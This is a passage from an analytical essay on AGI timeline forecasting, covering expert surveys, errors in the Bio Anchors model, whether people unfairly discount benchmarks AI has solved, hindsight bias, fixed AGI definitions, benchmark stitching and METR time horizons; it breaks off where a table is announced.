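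*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* notes that two well-known forecasters, Kokotajlo and Lifland, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Someone who steadily devalued each success wouldn't move their dates back and forth. Their changes look more like a response to news, whether or not the two forecasters weighed it correctly.

### Forecasts in 2026

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel when AGI would arrive. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

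These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the date for a 50% chance of AGI is later, when the chance under the assumption reaches 62.5% (50% divided by 80%). Under the assumption, the experts gave 2050 for a 50% chance and 2065 for a 75% chance, so the date would be about 2057. This is only approximate, since it combines medians from different questions.

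The panellists were also predicting one another's opinions, because they had to forecast when more than half of them would agree that AGI existed. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the other panellists will dispute it for ten years should answer 2045. The date may therefore include an allowance for other panellists raising their standards, even if the forecaster's own standard never changes. A comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, credits the institute with revising an earlier report after readers found an error in how it had presented a question of this kind.

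Shane Legg gave a much earlier date than the panel. In November 2026, according to Digg, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Minimal AGI is a lower standard than the panel's, so both forecasts could be right. That would require AI to take about two decades to get from ordinary ability to the level of a very good professional, or people to take a long time to agree that it had. A two-decade gap in ability seems unlikely at the recent pace of progress.

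A comparison of Anthropic's staff with the public roughly tests whether people with later timelines give AI less credit for what it can do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that researchers surveyed 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August, and that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. On average, staff thought AI would be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while employed adults said 28%.

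So the public's lower expectations don't seem to come from thinking that today's AI can do less. They could still come from devaluation, because two people can agree that AI writes good code and disagree about what that implies beyond coding. The two groups also differ in their experience of using AI. In the survey, 59% of Anthropic's staff said that AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of adults who use AI at work. People who have seen AI save that much time may reasonably expect more from the next model. Anthropic's staff also chose to work at an AI company and have a stake in its success, so their optimism isn't a neutral standard for judging everyone else.

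### Forecasts that started from the wrong numbers

Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress on measures such as revenue, which nobody can discount in hindsight by deciding that it never required intelligence. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecasts were also too low. For example, he estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and that he had often assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the faster pace didn't last.

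The best-known example of a wrong input is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report for Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation training an AGI would take, using several biological comparisons, such as the computing capacity of a human brain. She then estimated how quickly developers' effective computation was growing, meaning the amount they could use multiplied by the efficiency of their algorithms. AGI would become feasible when effective computation reached the amount needed for training. Her forecast centred on the 2050s.

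Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of the method has held up, but that effective computation grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. If AGI needed a trillion times as much effective computation as was available at the start, reaching it would take about 22 years at the expected rate and less than 12 at the actual rate. Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithmic efficiency, which improved by about 200% a year instead of 30%. When John Crox put measured rates into a later version of the model, it gave a date of about 2030 for AGI. That date is still uncertain because it depends on a guess about how much computation AGI needs.

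Cotra took her figure for algorithms mainly from a paper about AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. The computation needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency had improved by almost 70% a year. She assumed a slower rate, partly because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, so progress on it might be faster than progress towards an AI that could transform the economy. On a logarithmic scale, this discount accounts for about a third of the difference between 30% and 200%. The rest arose because matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and algorithms improve more slowly on easy tasks than at the frontier.

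Cotra openly gave her reason for discounting benchmark progress and applied the discount before she knew how things would turn out, so she didn't devalue anything retroactively. She also warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. But her case shows that a sensible-sounding discount can be wrong, and that it can push the forecast date later even when the forecaster never changes her mind about a test.

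### Separating devaluation from other causes

The surveys show that researchers have often underestimated AI, especially in 2022 and on mathematics. But like Hanson's survey, they can't show how much of this was due to devaluation, because nobody asked, before AI reached a milestone, how significant it would be.

Suppose that in a 2024 survey, a researcher expected AGI in 2050 but said she would change this to 2040 if AI either solved a Millennium Prize problem or ran a small company for a year without help. AI then solves the mathematical problem, and in a second survey she says 2049. The surveyors would first have to check whether she knows about the proof. If she doesn't, that explains why her estimate barely moved. If she does, they would have to ask what date she would give if the proof had never happened, because other news may have pushed her estimate later. If she says 2059, the proof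 moved her estimate ten years earlier, as she had said it would.

If she says 2050, the proof has changed her estimate by only one year. The survey should then ask how much the small company test would now change it. If she answers one year for that too, she has lost confidence in such tests generally and treats solved and unsolved tests alike. If she still says ten years, she has devalued only the test that AI passed. That is the uneven discount the argument describes, though she may have a good reason for it, such as something she learned from how AI found the proof.

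A simpler experiment would show half the respondents a list of tasks that AI has recently mastered before they give a date for AGI. If the list made their dates earlier, that would show that people forget or don't know about past successes. The experiment couldn't detect devaluation, because someone who knows the whole list and doesn't change her date may have discounted the successes or already counted them fully. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is better suited to the longer study, since the institute is due to question the same people for three years.

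## When discounting a solved benchmark is an error and when it is learning

We can't yet tell from surveys whether people discount solved tests unfairly, but we can still ask why they do it and whether their reasons are good.

In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, a 2024 blog post, Scott Alexander writes that after ELIZA, chess and the Winograd schemas, people proposed new signs of intelligence, such as creating art, inventing proofs, solving a hard scientific problem or getting someone to fall in love. Machines then did all of these, he says, "in the most ambiguous way possible". For example, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins, but it seemed as mechanical as a program that prints the digits of pi.

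One explanation for discounting solved benchmarks is that intelligence is unexpectedly easy to mimic. Another is that people's egos are too fragile to grant intelligence to a machine. A third is that intelligence always consists of parts that don't look intelligent, such as search, statistics and pattern matching, so it stops seeming intelligent as soon as anyone sees how it works. Alexander accepts all three. A single advance tends to strike him as a mere trick, but when he considers many together, he tends to think people have moved the goalposts. On reflection, he favours the third explanation.

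If intelligence is easy to mimic, a solved test deserves less credit, but a system that mimics intelligence may soon pass the unsolved tests too. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and imitating an accountant well enough to do the accounts would count as such work. Easy mimicry would therefore bring AGI closer under that definition, and would leave it far away only under definitions that include understanding.

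If people discount a solved benchmark out of pride, the discount isn't evidence about AI, and a forecaster should count the benchmark as progress again. If intelligence consists of unintelligent parts, "it's only search" is no longer a reason to discount a result, as McDermott argued about Deep Blue. In that case, forecasters who were waiting for one last special ingredient should shorten their timelines, but they still wouldn't know how many ordinary parts are missing.

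### Adding up weak evidence

Advances can each look minor and still be important together, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AGI is near, meaning within ten years. A machine then passes a test, and this result is 1.5 times as probable if AGI is near as it is if AGI is further away. Multiplying the odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio, gives 1.5 to 4, or a probability of about 27%, and a change that small is easy to dismiss.

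If five independent results each have a ratio of 1.5, their combined ratio is 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6. The odds are then 7.6 to 4.

| How the forecaster treats five results | Combined ratio | Chance that AGI is near |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them all | 1 | 20% |
| Counts them as one result seen five times | 1.5 | 27% |
| Counts them as two independent results | 2.25 | 36% |
| Counts them as five independent results | 7.6 | 65% |

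A forecaster who dismisses each result as it arrives stays at 20%, although no single dismissal looked like much of a mistake.

Real results are rarely independent. A model that knows more will do better on MMLU, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, so its scores on the first two partly predict its score on the third. Board games and conversation have less in common. The right answer for five real benchmarks would therefore lie between 27% and 65%, and nobody knows the true ratio for any of them.

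Failures are evidence too. Suppose the probability that machines would have passed a test by now is 60% if AGI is near and 40% if it isn't. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and a failure has a ratio of 40 to 60, or about 0.67. Five passes and five failures on such tests cancel out, so a forecaster who started with a 20% chance that AGI is near stays at 20%. If the forecaster counts only the failures, that chance falls to 3%.

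If a machine is equally likely to pass a test whether AGI is near or far, it is also equally likely to fail, so neither result is evidence of how far away AGI is. Anyone who decides that Deep Blue's win over Kasparov was uninformative for this reason should also disregard the decades in which computers lost to grandmasters.

A pass can still be weaker evidence than a failure. Suppose machines will pass an easy test with a probability of 99% if AGI is near and 90% if it is far. A pass then multiplies the odds that AGI is near by only 1.1, while a failure divides them by ten. This makes precise the view that passing benchmarks is necessary but not sufficient for AGI, and it lets a sceptic give little weight to passes and a lot to failures. However, the sceptic must have expected machines to pass even if AGI was far away, so someone who was astonished when a machine passed can't claim afterwards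 to have held this view.

### Experiments on human pride

Psychologists have tested whether pride leads people to discount AI's achievements. Benoît Monin and Erik Santoro of Stanford became interested in the question when AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they noticed people discussing its wins often seemed defensive and turned to what AI couldn't yet do.

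The two researchers listed 20 human attributes. Ten were attributes people think AI shares, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten were attributes people consider distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. About 800 people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. Five studies with 5,111 people supported the finding, and in one of them just mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the effect.

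Santoro and Monin also predicted that people would downgrade the attributes AI shares, which would have been the closest thing to retroactive devaluation. Instead, they report that participants "only boosted" the attributes they assumed AI couldn't emulate. In *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness* (2020), Cha, Baek and colleagues studied reactions to a Go champion's defeat by AI and also found no drop in the importance of the threatened attributes.

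People in these experiments therefore gave more weight to what AI still lacks, without giving less to what it has already achieved. Suppose each of the 20 attributes is worth 5 units and AI acquired the ten shared ones in 20 years. It has gained 50 units at 2.5 a year and needs another 20 years to gain the rest. If people now value the ten distinctive attributes at 6 units each, AI has 60 units left and needs 24 years. Pride would lengthen the timeline, but by much less than if people had also halved the credit for shared attributes such as logic and language. Few definitions of AGI require a machine to feel love, so actual forecasts could be unaffected.

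*Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, a later paper published in *BMC Psychology* in 2025, did find a devaluation. It describes three experiments with 920 Chinese participants. In the first, 80 people read that robots such as ChatGPT had remarkable "agency", the capacity to think and act. Another 80 read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum had very little, and 80 read nothing. Everyone then rated seven abilities, including planning and thought, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 4.65 among people who read about capable robots, 5.01 among those who read nothing and 5.20 among those who read about the Roomba.

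In the other two experiments, the researchers linked the drop to a feeling that the boundary between people and machines was blurring, though the effect was small when they induced that feeling directly. They suggest that earlier studies found no drop because those studies covered abilities such as computation and detecting sounds, which people had long thought machines shared.

The rating scale allows a simpler explanation. People who have just read that robots can plan may choose a number nearer the middle because they now think planning matters more to robots than they had thought, even if they still believe it matters just as much to humans. The experiment can't distinguish this from devaluation, because participants gave a single number for both judgements.

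In *When AI Does the Work*, Milanova and Wang (2026) showed identical public health slogans to 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people, telling some that an AI system had written them and others that a human professional had. People who thought AI had written the slogans found the task less meaningful and were less willing to put effort into it. According to the researchers' summary for Brookings, they also had less trust in AI's ability to write creative and persuasive slogans. The quality of the slogans can't explain that, since they were the same. But the effect on how meaningful people found the task was small, and writing slogans is not much of a milestone toward AGI.

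A single poll about what counts as AI can't show that anybody changed their mind. *Why We Keep Moving the Goalposts on Artificial Intelligence* (Gustafson, Goldberg and Gustafson, 2024) reports that 31% of 1,527 American adults counted navigation apps as AI and 38% counted translation tools, compared with 61% for chatbots. It concludes that people stop calling a technology AI once it becomes commonplace, and warns that this makes people underestimate progress. But only 58% counted humanoid robots that can hold a conversation, which were rare, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

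These studies make it plausible that pride affects how people talk about machines, but none of them collected forecasts of when AGI would arrive, so they don't show that pride has led anyone to predict a later date.

### Judging machines by what people find hard

People may also misjudge a test because they assume that whatever is hard for them is hard for a machine. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested this in *Human Learning about AI* with 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of them right and the average person 67%, but the problems people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT than the rest.

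In one study, 911 people predicted whether ChatGPT would solve a particular problem, then saw how it had done on a different one and could revise their prediction. At first they expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. They lost more confidence when they saw it fail an easy problem than when they saw it fail a hard one. They also gained more confidence when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one. These revisions would be sensible if they were judging a person, but the difficulty of the problem was no help in predicting ChatGPT's performance.

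In a second study, parents saw real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, explaining where in the car to install the seat is as unhelpful as recommending a brand of baby food, but no person would misunderstand the question in the second way. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, but only 39% of parents who saw the more absurd mistakes chose to receive a link to it at the end, compared with 49% of those who saw the more humanlike ones.

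Wikipedia's *AI effect* quotes the writer Fred Reed's complaint, "If I beat the world's chess champion, I'd be regarded as highly bright." He would be, because people who play chess that well can usually do many other things too, but Deep Blue couldn't do those other things. Reed's complaint relies on the inference that Dreyfuss and Raux found unreliable.

Their results give a good reason to discount some successes. If people overrate any machine that does something difficult, they gave chess too much weight and were right to lower it. But the same habit makes them overrate failures at easy tasks, such as counting the letter r in "strawberry", so a forecaster who corrects for it should give those failures less weight too. An easy task that AI can't do is still a gap if AGI must do everything people can, but it isn't a good guide to how large the gap is or how long it will last. For example,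 the ARC-AGI puzzles were easy for people, and AI solved each new version faster than the one before.

### Hindsight

After a machine passes a test, people may feel that it was bound to. Roese and Vohs (2012) define hindsight bias as people's tendency, once they know an outcome, to think it was easier to foresee than it had seemed at the time. A voter who gave Barack Obama a 60% chance of winning the presidency in August 2008 might look back after the election and say 80%. People may misremember their own forecast, decide that the event had to happen, or believe that they could have foreseen it.

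Hindsight bias is stronger when an event has a straightforward causal explanation. Surprise can also strengthen it, but only if people then find an explanation for the event. This suggests that solved benchmarks are especially likely to produce the bias, since engineers usually publish an explanation of how their systems work. Adam Frank attributes AI's success in mathematics to the subject's formal rules. That explanation had been available for decades, but hardly anyone had used it to predict the results of 2026.

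Hindsight bias can lengthen a timeline even if people don't change their minds about what a test measures. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress is fast, and that a certain proof has a 30% chance of appearing this year if progress is fast and a 5% chance if it is slow. When the proof appears, the likelihood ratio is 6, so the chance that progress is fast should rise to 60%. But suppose the forecaster gives AI full credit for the proof and now thinks it was likely all along, with a 70% chance if progress is fast and 60% if it is slow. The ratio is then less than 1.2, and the chance that progress is fast rises only to 23%.

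The psychological evidence for hindsight bias is good but not overwhelming. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a fairly modest average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Attempts to replicate Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiment, the first well-known one, have had mixed results. The entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* in FORRT's replication database lists a successful replication with 890 people in 2021 and failed ones in 2024 and 2025.

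In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that it is often rational to change your mind about what the evidence supported once you learn what happened. People are seldom certain what their evidence supports, and the outcome can help them find out. Suppose you know that some premises prove either a statement or its opposite, but the logic is too hard for you to tell which. If someone tells you that the statement is true, you should conclude that the premises prove it. Hedden accepts that people go wrong when they change their minds too much, or do it to protect their self-esteem.

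His argument can justify part of the discount on a solved test. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that a test requires a general method, and thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system has one. A system with a general method will pass. A system without one has a 50% chance of passing if the test doesn't require a general method, and no chance if it does.

In 100 cases like this, 20 systems have a general method and all of them pass, 16 on tests that require one and 4 on tests that don't. The other 80 systems can pass only tests that don't require a general method. Sixteen of them face such a test, and 8 of those pass. Of the 28 passes, 20 are by systems with a general method and 16 are on tests that require one. A pass should therefore raise the forecaster's estimate that the system has a general method from 20% to 71%, and lower the estimate that the test requires one from 80% to 57%.

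So it is rational to think less of a test because a machine passed it, but in this example the forecaster should also think much more of the machine. If examining the system then shows that its method is narrow, as with Deep Blue, confidence in the test should fall to zero. People go wrong when they skip the examination and reason that a language model solved the Winograd schemas, that language models aren't intelligent, and that the schemas therefore don't test intelligence. The claim that language models aren't intelligent needs separate evidence, because the test was supposed to help decide whether the model is intelligent.

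Roese and Vohs distinguish between using hindsight to plan for the future, which is learning from experience, and using it to judge what people could have known in the past. A forecaster has to do both. What engineers learned from Deep Blue should change how much weight a forecaster gives the next board game, but not anyone's record of how surprising the win was.

### The case that there was little to discount

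Some sceptics give solved benchmarks almost no credit because they think AGI depends on unsolved research problems that the benchmarks barely test. These problems typically include planning large tasks as a hierarchy of smaller ones, learning continually after training ends, learning from video, learning from few examples, generalising to unfamiliar situations and being reliable.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, illustrates the problem of learning from few examples. It trained on 971,000 human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the level of the best players. Self-driving cars illustrate the problem of reliability. They seemed almost finished for years, because getting a system to work 90% of the time is much easier than getting it to work 99.999% of the time, which some jobs require. On this view, language models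 have made no progress on any of these problems, so AGI is about as far away as it was before ChatGPT.

Someone who holds this view and wrote the list in advance isn't devaluing anything retroactively. The view also focuses on methods, which are a better guide than scores to what a system will be able to do next. But nobody has set pass marks for the list, such as how few examples a system would have to learn from or how reliable it would have to be, so the sceptics can go on reporting no progress whatever happens.

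By late 2026, the claim of no progress at all had become hard to defend. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and needed fewer actions than people on almost every level. That is some progress on both generalisation and learning from few examples, at least for small games with fixed rules. In 2025, some of the same sceptics cited scores near zero on ARC-AGI-2 as a sign of how little language models could do. They also said that a high score would show a little progress towards AGI. Systems have since passed 90%, so those sceptics should shorten their timelines a little. They have a better case on reliability, because Astra's results in office work were weak.

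Sceptics of this kind often add that nobody can predict when basic research problems will be solved, and that AGI might be 30 or 120 years away. If the date is that uncertain, it's hard to see how they can be confident that AGI won't arrive in the next ten years.

### When the destination comes into view

Criteria for AGI can also change because AI has come closer to them. The policy researcher Helen Toner wrote in 2026 that the differences between definitions of AGI once seemed like they might not matter much in practice. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a preschooler to a PhD graduate, it would have met all the definitions at roughly the same time. But its abilities turned out to be jagged, very strong in some areas and weak in others, so it may meet some definitions long before the rest.

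A person who said "human-level AI" in 2006 didn't have to decide whether that included reliability over a month of unsupervised work, because no system was close enough for it to matter. Adding that requirement now may look like moving the goalposts, but the person may only be spelling out what they always meant. *Summits and Goalposts* gives an example from a university seminar on friendships with chatbots. A student who had friends she knew only through text realised she had always assumed they would meet if one of them travelled nearby. She hadn't needed to state this condition of friendship until there were chatbots that couldn't satisfy it.

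This explanation is easy to abuse, since anyone can claim that a new requirement was implicit all along. One check is to apply the requirement to people. Most would agree that an employee who invents figures whenever the records are incomplete isn't competent, so reliability was probably part of the idea from the start. But few would expect an employee to make original scientific discoveries, so that requirement is new for anyone whose earlier standard was ordinary human ability.

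Serious people could hardly have claimed that AGI had arrived, as several did in 2025 and 2026, unless AI had come a long way. Some people also take the disagreement over such claims as a sign that AGI is near, because nobody argued about whether a spam filter was an AGI. But Toner's point about jagged abilities limits what a forecaster can infer from this disagreement. If AI can meet one definition of AGI decades before another, the disagreement could last for decades.

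### Four tests of a discount

*Summits and Goalposts* proposes a way to tell honest revisions from excuses, based on the work of the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Ptolemaic astronomers kept adding circles to their model of the heavens to fit observations, but the additions led to no new predictions. When Uranus strayed from its expected orbit, Newtonian astronomers calculated where an unseen planet should be, and an observer found Neptune there. By analogy, critics of a solved benchmark are doing good work if they produce a new theory and a new test, and bad work if they only explain why the latest success doesn't count. The essay considers the ARC-AGI series an example of good work.

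That is a fair standard for researchers, but a laboratory could produce excellent new tests for decades while forecasters forgot every old one. Forecasters also need to know whether the likelihood ratio of a pass is closer to 1 than people had supposed, and four questions help to answer that.

If a critic objected to a test before a machine passed it, the objection can't be the product of hindsight or wounded pride, and it shows that the critic thought a machine could pass while AGI was still far off. An objection made afterward needs better evidence, but it may still be right, because sometimes nobody can know how a system works until somebody builds it.

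Discounting a solved benchmark is learning if the method that solved it was narrow. Engineers can build a machine for a single task whether AGI is near or far, so the success of such a machine is about equally likely in both cases. It doesn't matter here whether the method is easy to understand.

A method can look narrow and turn out not to be, so a forecaster should check whether the skill transferred to other tasks that the system or its successors went on to do. This may take years to become clear, and if the skill did transfer, the forecaster should restore the credit withheld earlier.

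A critic who discounts a solved benchmark should judge unsolved ones by the same standard, but needn't give every test the same weight. Neuroskeptic treats biology differently from mathematics because no computer program can check a biological claim as Lean checks a proof, which is a real difference between the two fields. A critic who calls every solved task mere calculation and every unsolved one true thought hasn't identified any difference between the tasks.

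How much a solved benchmark should be discounted depends on how the system solved it and how well the skill transfers to other tasks. When a critic raised the objection and how they treat unsolved tests are better evidence of whether that critic is biased.

| Success | Objection beforehand? | Narrow method? | Did the skill transfer? | Unsolved tests doubted equally? | Fair discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
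| Deep Blue at chess, 1997 | By a few | Yes | No | Rarely; many turned to Go | Large |
| AlphaGo at Go, 2016 | Searle's argument covered it | Partly | Yes, to other games by late 2017 | Little sign of it | Moderate, later smaller |
| Language models on Winograd schemas, 2019–2023 | Yes, from 2018 | Partly, in early models | Yes, but less well to reworded sentences | Little sign of it | Large, later smaller |
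| GPT-4.5 in the Turing test, 2025 | Yes, from 1964 | No, but it needed a persona | Scores didn't track other abilities | Some critics rejected the test whatever the result | Large, for failures too |
| o3 on ARC-AGI-1, 2024 | Yes, by Chollet | Disputed | Hardly, at first | Unclear | Moderate |
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | Yes, by ARC Prize | No | Unevenly; weak at office work | Unclear | Small to moderate |
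| Language models on expert exams, 2023–2026 | Yes, by most of the makers | No, but developers train for such questions | Partly | Not by Riemer and Peter | Moderate |
| Claude and the Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | Few on record | No, but it relied on automatic checking | Too early to say | By some, with specific reasons | Small for mathematics, larger for fields without a checker |

Another forecaster could reasonably fill in several of these cells differently. The chess row is the least disputable, because the narrow method and the lack of transfer both support a large discount. If Hofstadter had estimated a date for AGI in 1996, his new view of chess would have improved the estimate, but his belief that music requires a soul might still have made it a bad one.

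The Winograd schemas are nearly the opposite case. Critics in 2018 were right about the models of their day, but the same discount became less reasonable as general-purpose models came to use pronouns correctly in almost everything they wrote. Alexander says he knows of nobody who still claims that models can't do this. Critics have to reconsider the discount with each new generation of models, but people who have dismissed a test seldom go back to it.

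How much to discount the proof of the Riemann hypothesis depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. The proof came from Claude, a general-purpose model, and few people had put an objection on record, so there is little reason to doubt that AI can now do the most difficult research mathematics. The proof is much weaker evidence about when AI will run a hospital or a biology laboratory, because a hospital manager can't check every step of the work as Claude could.

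The column about unsolved tests has the weakest evidence. Critics usually explain at length why a success doesn't count, but rarely say how much they would learn from the next one. The argument about timelines depends on comparing the two judgments, and in most of these cases the critics haven't published enough to do so.

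## Ways to correct timeline estimates

Forecasters can at least make their judgements checkable, which critics rarely do. They can decide in advance what would count as AGI, or measure progress in a way that still includes old results.

### A fixed list of abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, complain that the criteria for AGI shift whenever AI masters another task. They define AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in mental tasks as a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they use Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of human test results. Ten abilities each count for 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

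| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

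Each ability is divided into narrower ones with their own points. Retrieval, for example, has six points for producing ideas and words fluently and four for not making things up. Both models got four points for fluency and none for not making things up. The list describes tasks, not particular datasets, so evaluators can replace a leaked or saturated test without changing the definition.

A fixed scoring scheme protects past progress from devaluation. GPT-5 keeps its ten points for mathematics even if people later decide that mathematics is only calculation. But the cap also means that progress in research mathematics adds nothing, because GPT-5 already had full marks for a section that stops at calculus.

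A forecaster can check a date extrapolated from total scores by extrapolating each ability separately. In the scores published by Hendrycks and colleagues, AI gained 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at the same rate it would gain the other 43 by early 2029. However, 23 of those 43 points are for storing memories, retrieving them and speed. AI made no measured progress on these three abilities, so extrapolating them separately gives no date. More recent scores would help, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website.

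Critics mostly object to the weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines an AI that scores 90% on speed and zero on storing memories. It gets nine points for its speed, but Reynolds doubts that a system that can't retain anything new can be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They say a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. They also accept that other weights could be reasonable.

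*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) keeps the ten scores but combines them in a way that penalises weak spots. If a system scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 50%, the geometric mean is 30% and the harmonic mean is 18%. Fourati averages over a range of such means, which gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. At that rate of improvement, AI would reach 100% in 2036, compared with 2029 if the same test results are combined with an ordinary average.

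The stricter measure, the geometric mean, is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's geometric mean is then 16%. Replacing zeros with 1% instead would raise it to about 39%.

Fourati also argues that 24% is more realistic than the ordinary average because GPT-5 scored only 10 to 18% on ARC-AGI-2. That reasoning uses a test AI was still failing as the true measure of progress, the habit the list was meant to correct. Systems passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 about a year later.

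*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the list of ten abilities because psychologists had settled on it before anyone graded an AI against it. The paper distinguishes the list from the tests and weights, which AI researchers chose later. The list may also leave out important skills. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd counts original research and leading a company among the especially important ones, and the list has no separate entry for either. A forecaster who expects AGI to do those things needs a longer list, and should write it before looking at the scores.

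### One scale for old and new tests

A forecaster who looks only at the newest tests sees little progress, as the ARC-AGI series showed. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put old and new tests on a single scale. Their method, benchmark stitching, estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together, from this formula:

Score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

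Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its ability. Each test has its own slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases.

A small example shows how the tests link up. Suppose every slope is 1.

1. Set the difficulty of an old test at 0. An old model scores 50% on it, so that model's ability is also 0.
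2. A newer model scores 88% on the old test, which puts its ability at 2.
3. The newer model scores only 27% on a hard new test, so the new test's difficulty is 3.
4. The newest model scores 73% on the new test, so its ability is 4.

The newest model is therefore four units ahead of the old one, though the two never took the same test. The formula also predicts that the newest model would score 98% on the old test.

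Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No set of abilities, difficulties and slopes reproduces real scores exactly, so a computer looks for the closest fit. It starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. Shifting or stretching the whole scale would fit the data equally well, so the researchers fix the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

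Stitching also makes it harder for a forecaster to lower the credit for a solved test while leaving the unsolved one as hard as before. Suppose the newer model in the example had seen some of the old test's answers and would otherwise have scored 73% on it. Its estimated ability then falls from 2 to 1. But it still scored 27% on the new test, so that test's estimated difficulty falls from 3 to 2, and the newest model's estimated ability falls from 4 to 3.

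On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year, and the pace roughly doubled around April 2024. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the overall trend to about 4.4 in October 2028 and converted that into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range from under 3 weeks to 30 weeks. *From AGI to ASI* calls benchmark stitching "a sound framework for capability extrapolations", though it shares an author with Ho and colleagues' paper.

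Epoch AI now publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A single score hides differences between subjects. For example, Astra scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167.

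The method is least reliable for the hardest tests. Most models score close to zero on a new benchmark, so their scores don't show whether it is slightly too hard or far too hard. Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest tests are probably too high. This would make the unsolved tests look more distant than they are, as devaluation does, but the cause is a shortage of data.

The index also has the same gaps as the tests it combines. Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from its own work. None, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee. Nobody knows what score would correspond to AGI, so the index can show how fast AI is improving but not how far it is from AGI.

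### Measuring tasks by how long people take

The evaluation group METR publishes time horizons, which have a unit that is easier to interpret. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large set, mostly software work. A model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. A model with a 12-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert 12 hours, though the model doesn't necessarily work for 12 hours itself.

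The timeline estimate depends heavily on the required success rate. Huxiu cites a time horizon that falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required rate rises from 50% to 80%. The other two rows below extend the same curve, and the last column is based on the assumption that horizons double every four months.

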